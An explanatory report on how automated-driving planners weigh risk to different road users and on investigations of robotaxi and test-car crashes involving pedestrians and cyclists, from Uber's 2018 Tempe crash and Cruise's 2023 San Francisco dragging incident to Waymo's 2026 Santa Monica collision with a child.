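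Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot can detect that driver well and may score the move as safe, but the other driver doesn't know the car is there. Their planner also estimates how predictable the car is to everyone else. Over 683 simulated scenes, balancing both points of view raised the car's risk score by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with using only the car's, and lowered the score for every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. A version that used only the others' points of view did worst overall because it put the car in so much danger. The scenes were junctions, merges and a highway, and the researchers set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, so the exact percentages may not hold for a cyclist on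 a city street.

These results support the argument that weights distribute risk even if nobody intends them to. A company that tuned its planner only for passengers' comfort and safety could put cyclists in extra danger without writing any code that mentions cyclists. The extra risk would depend on how people travel rather than who they are, but it could still affect some groups more than others if, for example, poorer people walked more. A detector that missed some people more often than others would add to the problem.

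The public seems fairly willing to let cars protect others. Krügel and Uhl showed a representative sample of 1,807 Germans a picture of an automated car between two other road users and let them slide it left or right. Moving the car closer to one side raised the chance of a fatal collision there. Participants left more room for the vehicle with more people in it, and did so just as much when they imagined themselves inside the automated car, although the middle position was the safest for them. They were more generous than participants in the study by Bonnefon and colleagues, where the deaths were certain. With a cyclist on one side and a car with a single occupant on the other, participants gave the cyclist slightly more room, but the difference could have been due to chance. As the number of people in the other car rose, participants moved the automated car closer to the cyclist.

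Several research groups have since built protection for pedestrians and cyclists into the cost function. The planner in *Intention-based and Risk-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Complex Traffic Scenarios* (2024) has a separate "care cost" for them. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a planner to reduce ethical risk by replaying rare dangerous events more often during learning. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) came closest to the Moral Machine in *The Ethical Decision Head*, training driving software on people's choices between outcomes in 200 scenes of imminent collision. One version is meant to minimise casualties and another to hold its course. Neither goal involves ranking people by age or status, but software that learns from human choices could pick up such rankings if the scenes showed those traits. The Moral Machine suggests that many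 people's choices would reflect them.

### Rules on choosing between people

Germany became the first country to issue official guidance on the question in 2017, when its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules. The seventh, as Awad and colleagues report, puts human life above animal life in a dilemma, which matches Moral Machine players' preference. The ninth prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the players' strong preference for sparing the young. The ninth rule also leaves open whether engineers may program a car to reduce the number of deaths, but it bars people who create a risk from sacrificing those who have no part in it. Awad and colleagues predicted a strong public backlash the first time a car that follows such a rule kills children in a dilemma.

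In 2021 Germany made the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics legally binding. Section 1e of its Road Traffic Act requires a driverless car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority, and the ban applies when the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another. The European Union's 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban and also say that the car may not prioritize its occupants' lives over those of people outside it. Neither law applies to robotaxis in the United States.

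The European clause about occupants addresses a fear that comes largely from a single interview. At the 2016 Paris motor show, Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, said that if the company's future driverless cars could be sure of saving only one person, they should "save the one in the car," according to Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*. Fortune (2016) reported his reasoning that crashes are chaotic and sacrificing the passenger may not save the people outside, so the car should protect the lives it has most control over.

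Within two weeks Mercedes said that the magazine *Car and Driver* had misquoted him. Its parent company, Daimler, stated that "neither programmers nor automated systems are entitled to weigh the value" of human lives. Motor Authority reported the company's view that it would be wrong, and possibly illegal, for a car to actively choose to harm someone to avoid another harm. Nearly nine years later, Milford and colleagues still wrote that Mercedes had announced it would put occupants first. Daimler's statement addressed only the ranking of lives. A company that refuses to rank them may still have to decide how much room its cars give a cyclist when there is a truck on the other side.

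### What outsiders can check

Geisslinger and colleagues published the code for their planner, so anyone can inspect it, but robotaxi operators keep their code private. An investigator with full access to a conventional planner could read its weights and logs, but the public can see only patents, company statements and how the cars behave.

Even full access to an end-to-end network might not settle the matter, since the network may have no separate weight for a cyclist's safety. Replaying a scene with different people in it would avoid the need to find such a weight, but doing so on a robotaxi's real software requires the company's cooperation. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that it is especially important for end-to-end systems that ethics move beyond sacrificial dilemmas and look at judgement in ordinary traffic.

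Ordinary traffic does offer outsiders one way in, at least where the planner uses the same weights in everyday driving as in emergencies. Suppose the chance of hitting a cyclist falls exponentially with the passing gap *d*, as *p* = *p*₀*e*^(−*d*/*k*), and each metre of extra gap costs the planner *c* in comfort and lane position. The cheapest gap is then

*d* = *k* ln(*m* *S* *p*₀ / *k* *c*)

where *m* is the weight on that person's safety. Halving *m* shrinks the gap by *k* ln 2, whatever the other values are. If *k* is 30 centimetres, the car would pass members of the disfavoured group about 20 centimetres closer every time, and roadside cameras could measure that over a few hundred passes. A difference of this kind would show unequal treatment but not, by itself, intent. If the gaps were equal, a general discount would be unlikely. A rule that applied only in emergencies would not affect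 ordinary passing at all, and to find it someone would have to read the code or replay the emergency.

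## The crash investigations in Tempe (2018) and San Francisco (2023)

Companies keep their driving software private, but after a serious crash investigators can obtain its logs. The records from two crashes with pedestrians are detailed enough to trace what the software did from one fraction of a second to the next. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman another car had just hit, then dragged her along the street. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis four years later.

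### Tempe, March 2018

The fullest account of the Tempe crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents to prevent more of them, and it does not assign blame. Uber gave the agency the car's data and a playback of what the sensors had recorded.

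At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes of Mill Avenue, 380 feet south of the nearest crosswalk. She was crossing from left to right ahead of a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The car was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Because it was a test car, Uber had an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

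| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Radar detects her; no predicted path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | She will stay still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | She will stay still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | She will travel along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and travelling along the left lane |
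| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | She will stay still |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | She will travel along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | She will stay still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | She is in the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | The delay ends; a warning sounds and the car plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Bicycle | The operator turns the wheel |

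The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

Despite the darkness, the car's radar detected the pedestrian from more than 100 metres away, and the system tracked her until the crash. In the dashcam video that the police released, she becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, and Tempe's police chief at first suggested that the crash was unavoidable. NTSB investigators went to the road at the same time of night and found that visibility was considerably better than in the video. The police later concluded that the crash was entirely avoidable.

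The software wrongly predicted where Herzberg was going. It gave most labelled objects a likely goal, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It gave no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. The software also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but it discarded them whenever the label changed. Herzberg's label changed more than half a dozen times in under five seconds, so the software never built up a record of her moving steadily sideways. It did not predict that she would cross into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

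Uber had also made no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk, which the NTSB gives as the reason the system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The software could predict that someone would cross mid-block only if it measured their speed for long enough while continuing to label them a pedestrian. Because it never gave Herzberg that label and repeatedly erased her tracking history, it could not predict that she would cross.

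One of the software's mistakes was planning, 1.5 seconds before impact, to pass Herzberg on the right, the direction she was walking in. The log shows that it predicted she would stand still and chose a path around her current position. Someone who saw only the car's path might mistake this for pursuit.

### Braking, and the people who should have caught the error

When the software finally predicted a collision, it waited one second before acting. Uber built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay applied whenever avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. During that second the software rechecked the hazard, and the operator was supposed to take over, although no alarm sounded. If the car could still avoid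 the crash after the delay, it would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and slow gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The delay probably did less harm than the earlier mistakes. By a rough calculation from the NTSB figures, the car was a little over 20 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that instant would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 20 mph. But Uber limited how fast braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. The software first labelled her a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was nearly 50 metres away. Even within Uber's limits, it could have stopped in a little over 40 metres, so a correct prediction at that point would have saved her.

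The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg too, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize between commands from two sources. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its own system on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. Still, the NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

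The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had a television show streaming on her phone. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She had completed the same test route 73 times. Long experience of a system that usually works makes people pay less attention to it, which is known as automation complacency. Uber had made this worse by reducing the crew from two people to one. It had a camera pointing at the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

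The NTSB named as the probable cause Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and operator supervision as contributing factors and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The software's errors appear among the findings but not in the probable cause. Because the agency expected an experimental system to fail sometimes, it judged Uber mainly on how the company had prepared for failure.

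In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

The log contains no evidence that the outcome depended on who Herzberg was. The software had trouble with a person pushing a bicycle sideways across a road, away from a crosswalk, and probably would have had the same trouble with someone else doing so. Such a situational failure could still produce unequal risk if some groups cross such roads more often than others. Herzberg had no home address, and Mill Avenue has no sidewalk there, but the investigation did not examine who usually walks along it. A one-day count found 66 pedestrians on that stretch, though a nearby concert may have raised the number.

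After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake hard to reduce the force of an impact. The company also made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving and put a second operator back in the car.

### San Francisco, October 2023

The Cruise car was driverless, so no operator could catch its mistakes. In January 2024 Cruise (2024) filed the results of two investigations with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's robotaxi regulators. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, had analysed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel had examined what the company told officials. Both were working for Cruise. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) pointed out that Exponent often works for defendants and that much of its analysis is blacked out. The timings below come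 from the car's recorded data and video, but outsiders cannot check all of Exponent's calculations from that material.

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light at Market Street. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had. The police considered the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault.

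For the robotaxi this was a secondary crash, because the Nissan hit the woman first and sent her into its path. The robotaxi's software detected her 38 seconds before the car hit her and correctly labelled her a pedestrian. It also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could lead to a collision. But it did not account for where a collision might send her, and in the seconds after the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi sped up slightly, from 17.6 to 19.1 mph. The software identified her only intermittently as she tumbled. The robotaxi began to brake a quarter of a second before the impact, when it detected something in its way, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

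Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid her even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. According to Exponent, braking could have prevented contact if it began at least 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. She was just landing in the lane at that point, about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. Exponent estimated that a surprised driver at night needs two to three seconds to react, but software can respond much faster. To use those 2.1 seconds, however, the robotaxi would have had to brake for a crash in the next lane before anything had entered its own.

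### Why the car dragged her

The robotaxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second with the woman underneath it, then drove forward again because of two errors about position.

After Cruise's software registered a collision, its response depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. It inferred this from where it had last tracked the object. The woman had been lying low on the road, where the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. From this the software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It treated side impacts as less serious, so it was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop and staying where it was, as it would have after a frontal impact.

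The car was already in that lane, but Cruise's map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position as a place to stop. The car drove on to find another, dragging the woman about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 mph.

One of its side cameras recorded her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. The car stopped because her body was resisting its movement, which made the left rear wheel turn at a different speed from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and ordered an immediate stop. Otherwise the car could have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over, according to an account of a Cruise leadership meeting that day. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

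In San Francisco, unlike in Tempe, the changing labels did not cause the worst error. After a collision, Cruise's software treated a pedestrian like any other object that was not a vehicle, so a different label would not have kept the car still. The error depended on the woman's position on the road and how much of her the lidar could detect. Someone else lying in the same position would probably have been hurt in the same way.

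There is also no evidence that anyone took control of the car. Cruise told California officials that the car had moved on its own, and that remote staff gave it no input until its final stop. Exponent found no failed sensors or computer hardware. In both the fatal Tempe crash and the near-fatal San Francisco one, the car was following its design in a situation its designers had not anticipated.

The main federal regulator of vehicle safety, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had meanwhile opened an investigation of how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It had received two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. On November 7 the company recalled its collision software. The recall covered what the cars did after a collision, but not how they behaved at crosswalks. NHTSA's *ADS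 Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) lists 950 affected units and a remote software update as the remedy, and Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) gives the share with the defect as 100%. NHTSA's summary closing the investigation quoted Cruise's description of the trigger, a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground in the path of" the car.

### What Cruise left out

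Cruise staff knew about the dragging before the company briefed any regulator. At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, an engineer told colleagues in an internal chat that the car appeared to have moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had heard this before that day's first meetings with officials, according to the Quinn Emanuel report in Cruise's filing. Senior managers were preoccupied with news stories that left out the Nissan and blamed the robotaxi for everything. The company kept telling reporters that its car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", although some communications staff now knew this was false. The public first heard about the dragging on October 6, when *Forbes* quoted a San Francisco politician.

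Cruise planned to play a 45-second video in its meetings with officials and wait for questions. Nobody from the company mentioned the dragging to NHTSA, and the part of the video that showed it did not play because of a poor internet connection. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon.

Accounts of the meeting with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, conflict. The DMV maintained that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who were there remembered playing all of it, and an examination of the presenter's computer could not settle the question. Two employees told Quinn Emanuel they had heard that a colleague was relieved afterwards that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Their evidence is second-hand, but nobody disputes that Cruise failed to point out the dragging.

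The written reports are clearer evidence. The Standing General Order, issued in 2021 and since amended, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA. The form asked for details from before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the reports largely to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first one. The lawyers who reviewed his draft did not add it. In the second report, ten days after the crash, Cruise said there were no updates. It first included the dragging in the third report, in November, after General Motors had pressed for it.

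On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The department said the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether Cruise's vehicles could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and that the company's silence about the pull-over had made the danger harder to judge. Cruise soon stopped driverless operation everywhere. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

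Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. The firm had interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but none of the regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the charge for three years if it met their conditions. Claims Journal (2024) quoted Martha Boersch, head of the office's criminal division, as saying that companies that want to share the roads "must be fully truthful in their reports".

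Two other regulators penalised Cruise for what it failed to disclose. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for the incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash*. The company paid another $112,500 in a settlement with the California Public Utilities Commission, Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reported. The three penalties total just over $2.1 million.

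Cruise's admission of intent concerned a report, and is not evidence of whether anyone meant the car to hurt people. But Cruise held the data that explains the dragging, and the DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency.

### What one crash can prove

Investigators with full logs can establish how a crash happened, often in great detail, and their explanation may apply to the whole fleet. The Volvo that killed Herzberg ran the same system as Uber's other Volvos in Tempe and elsewhere, and every Cruise vehicle covered by the recall had the faulty collision response.

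Neither investigation replayed its crash with a different person in the same position, so neither could prove that the system treats everyone alike. Volvo's simulations changed only Herzberg's speed and angle and assumed perfect sensors, which would have hidden any difference in how well the sensors detected different people. Both investigations explain the crashes without reference to who the victims were, but a detector could still miss some people more often than others in other scenes.

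A single crash also gives very little information about how often such crashes happen. By March 2018 Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times. The company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. None involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. That record gave little warning of how badly the cars could handle a person crossing the road with a bicycle.

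By Cruise's count, the San Francisco crash was its first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles. If such crashes happen at random, one in five million miles gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of one in about 900,000 miles to one in about 200 million. This range also assumes that the crash did not prompt the decision to count the miles.

In a risk analysis, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of the faulty software once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to the recall chronology published by NHTSA. At that rate, a small fleet might never have such a collision, but a fleet that drove 200 million miles, as Waymo's has, would have between two and 20 if nobody fixed the software.

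## Crash investigations and reports since 2024

Later crashes have much less public documentation than those in Tempe and San Francisco. For most, the public record is a short report by the operator, sometimes with a police statement or a lawsuit to compare it with. Most of the cars in these crashes belong to Waymo. In the best-documented case, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026.

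### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, a Waymo dropped off a passenger outside the school, turned left and headed north along 24th Street with nobody inside. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary summary that draws on video from the school and the car, gives the fullest account of what followed. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out on the kerb side of the last one, went round its front and hurried into the road from behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in daylight on a dry road. It braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Fire department staff examined her and she went home without going to hospital, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny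 after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB places it in a queue. NHTSA also reports other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. In both accounts, there were plenty of signs that a child might run out.

Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB has confirmed the initial speed but has not published the speed at contact.

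The car responded better after the impact than the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman in 2023. It stopped in its lane almost at once and stayed there. A remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

### Reaction time and approach speed

Waymo also claimed that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The figure comes from the company's peer-reviewed model of how people respond to a hazard. The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted that the claim was hard to verify because Waymo had released no video of the crash.

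Some arithmetic helps in judging it. Suppose a car approaches at speed *v*, its brakes take hold after a delay *t*, and it then slows at a constant rate *a*. Its speed *u* when it reaches a person who appeared at distance *d* is given by

*u*² = *v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *vt*)

If two drivers start from the same speed and distance and brake equally hard, the distance cancels out. The difference between their delays is

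*t*₂ − *t*₁ = (*u*₂² − *u*₁²) / 2*av*

With firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, a driver who braked only 0.3 seconds later than the car did would have hit the girl at 14 mph instead of 6 mph. People are often slower than software by more than that, so Waymo's claim is plausible. It may even understate how fast a human driver would have hit her, since braking half a second later than the car did would have meant hitting her at the full 17 mph.

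The same formula shows how much the speed at impact depends on approach speed. Waymo hasn't published how far away the girl was when she came into view, but if the car's delay was half a second, the distance was about 7.4 metres. The table gives the speed at impact for other approach speeds and delays, assuming that distance and the same braking.

| Approach speed | Brakes after 0.5 s | Brakes after 0.8 s | Brakes after 1 s |
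|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9 mph | 13 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph | 17 mph |
| 20 mph | 14 mph | 20 mph | 20 mph |
| 25 mph | 22 mph | 25 mph | 25 mph |

By Waymo's figures, its car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going 15 mph instead of 17 mph, assuming she had appeared at the same distance. This holds whatever the true delay and braking force were. Braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph (17² − 6² = 253) takes more road than stopping from 15 mph (15² = 225). A slower car also covers less ground before its brakes take hold.

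A speed of 15 mph is relevant because the crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a school zone with that limit, in another school zone with a 25 mph limit. If the girl appeared 7.4 metres ahead of the car, it had left the slower zone only about five metres earlier. The car could have accelerated normally from 15 to 17 mph in that distance, so it may have obeyed both limits. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the slower zone.

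Waymo's comparison can't show whether 17 mph was too fast, because it puts the hypothetical human driver in the same situation as the car. It measures how quickly a driver reacts once a child is visible, and leaves out what a careful driver might have done on seeing a crossing guard and a line of parents' cars. At 10 mph, a human with a one-second reaction time would have stopped in time.

Many human drivers would have been going faster, though. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies automated vehicles, argued that Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones while many humans do not, and that the girl's injuries would have been much worse at a higher speed. Even a driver who reacted as quickly as the software would have hit her at 22 mph if they had been driving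 at the 25 mph limit. The car therefore probably did better than a typical driver would have, but worse than a very cautious one.

### Two unfinished investigations

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation five days after the crash to determine whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. The evaluation covered an estimated 3,067 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. The agency also planned to examine how the cars behave in and around school zones, whether they obey the speed limits there, and what the car in the crash did after the impact.

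NHTSA also asked Waymo in writing how many times each car had driven through a school zone, how the company maps these zones and works out their speed limits, and how the cars detect children and groups of children. The number of trips would help show whether one such crash is a lot or a little for the amount of driving Waymo does near schools. The published version of Waymo's reply leaves out all the answers.

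The NTSB, which cannot order a recall, is investigating separately. Neither agency has published a conclusion. In November, Reuters reported that NHTSA had opened a new inquiry into Waymos passing school buses, and mentioned the Santa Monica case as a separate matter (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times).

In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis, alleging that they break the speed limit in active school zones and linking to three videos. The agency opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). NHTSA listed no crashes or injuries, and the review doesn't mean that the agency accepts the allegation.

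### A cyclist behind a truck

A San Francisco crash in February 2024 resembled the one in Santa Monica. By Waymo's account, its car stopped at a four-way junction, waited for a large oncoming truck to pass through, and then took its turn. A cyclist riding close behind the truck, hidden from the car, turned left across its path. The car braked hard once it had a clear view, but too late. The cyclist left the scene with what Waymo described as minor scratches.

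Here the car was just starting to move, so a lower approach speed would have made less difference than in Santa Monica. It could have waited another second or so, until it could see the road behind the truck. Drivers at four-way stops seldom wait that long, and a car that always did would hold up everyone behind it. Engineers make that trade-off when they set a planner's weights.

### Injuries from doors

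A robotaxi can also injure a cyclist while stopped. On February 16, 2025, Jenifer Hanki was cycling along Seventh Street in San Francisco when a passenger opened the rear door of a stopped Waymo into her path. She alleged, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1537* (2026), that the car had stopped at a kerb where stopping was forbidden, and that a second Waymo had moved into the bike lane, leaving her less room to escape. She hit the door and then the second car, and reported brain, spine and soft-tissue injuries.

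Waymo's cars have a system called Safe Exit that is supposed to alert passengers to hazards before they get out. Hanki alleges that it failed to warn this passenger. A cyclist at 12 mph covers more than five metres a second and needs about nine metres to stop, allowing a second to react and ordinary bicycle brakes. The car therefore has to monitor the lane behind it after parking and warn the passenger while the cyclist is still some way off. Without a driver to tell passengers to wait, a robotaxi depends on them to heed the alert, unless it keeps the doors locked.

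Hanki sued Waymo and Alphabet in San Francisco's superior court in June 2025. *Complaint for Damages; Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed by her lawyers, Bay Area Bicycle Law, includes a claim of intentional battery. As the cycling news site road.cc reported her case, she claims that Waymo knows its cars are "dooring" cyclists and tolerated the danger, not that the cars went after her. If she is right, that would be a serious failing by the company, but it would not be targeting by design, since the same thing could have happened to anyone cycling past at that moment. The AI Incident Database added the case in June 2026 and lists no outcome.

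In November 2025, a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage boy who was getting out of it, and stayed there until emergency crews lifted one side of the car. He went to hospital with moderate injuries. A Waymo spokesperson said he had opened the door while the car was moving at 35 mph and tried to leave before it stopped. A police officer at the scene heard him say that the car had told him to get out, although it was in the middle of the street. KQED reported both accounts, and recordings from inside the car might explain the difference.

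Neither system dealt well with a person trapped under the car. Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still, and this one remained on someone's foot. A month before the Scottsdale case, the death of a cat called KitKat in San Francisco pointed to the same weakness. The cat had spent several seconds beneath a stationary Waymo before the car pulled away and crushed it. Video showed a woman crouching beside the car to coax the cat out, the Los Angeles Times reported, and critics said a human driver would easily have noticed something was wrong. A cat is much harder to detect than a person, but the car pulled away even though the crouching woman was in plain view.

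### Zhuzhou

Outsiders have less information about crashes in China, where regulators do not routinely publish crash reports like those NHTSA collects under its Standing General Order. In December 2025 a robotaxi hit pedestrians in Zhuzhou, a city in Hunan province. Without the kind of log that investigators obtained in Tempe, nobody outside the company and the authorities can tell whether the software missed the pedestrians, misjudged where they were going or reacted too late. The collision alone is not evidence that it was intentional.

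### Crashes that reached a Waymo second

Several alarming entries in the American records describe crashes that another driver started. Early on July 26, 2026, a car hit a woman who was pushing a cart across Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles, then crossed the double yellow line and ran into the front of an oncoming Waymo. The woman was in critical condition, and two of the Waymo's riders reported injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, which compares Waymo's report to NHTSA with local news coverage. Nothing in the report or the coverage suggests that the Waymo touched her. The headline of ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) could easily give another impression, although the article gives the order of events.

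In Miami Beach the same month, a Waymo slowed for a pedestrian, then stopped because a car was pulling out from the opposite kerb. That car began a U-turn and hit a cyclist. The cyclist fell, and the bicycle slid into the front of the stationary Waymo. Waymo reported the crash because the cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. Its report appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, with the street names and exact date removed.

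According to Waymo, another vehicle pushed a police car into one of its cars waiting at a red light in Miami, and one of the Waymo's occupants went to hospital. No pedestrian or cyclist was involved. Police were still investigating when CBS News published *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*.

Some entries barely amount to a crash. In July 2024 a Waymo leaving a San Francisco car park stopped for a cyclist, who passed in front of it and slowed down. According to Waymo's report to the California DMV, the cyclist then reached out and touched the stationary car, backed up slightly, dropped the bicycle and fell over. Waymo called it an "alleged collision". A simple tally would count it as a crash with a cyclist, just like the one behind the truck.

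The Standing General Order covers such cases because it requires reports based on whether an automated car was involved and how serious the outcome was, regardless of who caused the crash. Fault is often in dispute for months, so exempting blameless crashes would let the operator decide which ones the public hears about. It would also have hidden important failures from regulators, such as the Cruise car dragging the woman after a human driver had hit her.

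Raw crash counts are a poor measure of how often the cars hurt people. A more useful record would keep every crash and note whether the automated car touched the person, whether it was moving and whether something else had hit the person first. According to available accounts, the Waymo in Los Angeles never touched the pedestrian and the one in Miami Beach was not moving. But most of those details come from the operator. Police and reporters were also at the scene in Los Angeles, but the public has little beyond Waymo's own description of what happened in Miami Beach.

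### A fatal crash with driver assistance

In November 2023, a Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving, which a human driver is supposed to supervise, hit and killed Johna Story, 71, near Rimrock, Arizona. She had gotten out of her car to direct traffic around a highway collision caused by sun glare. Engadget's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* describes this as the first reported pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automated driving technology. Her family sued, and the two sides settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms.

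Full Self-Driving was a Level 2 system. Glare is a hard problem for any such system because it can affect the cameras and the driver's eyes at once, leaving the driver least able to help when help is most needed. Lidar, which Tesla doesn't use, would not depend on sunlight in the same way.

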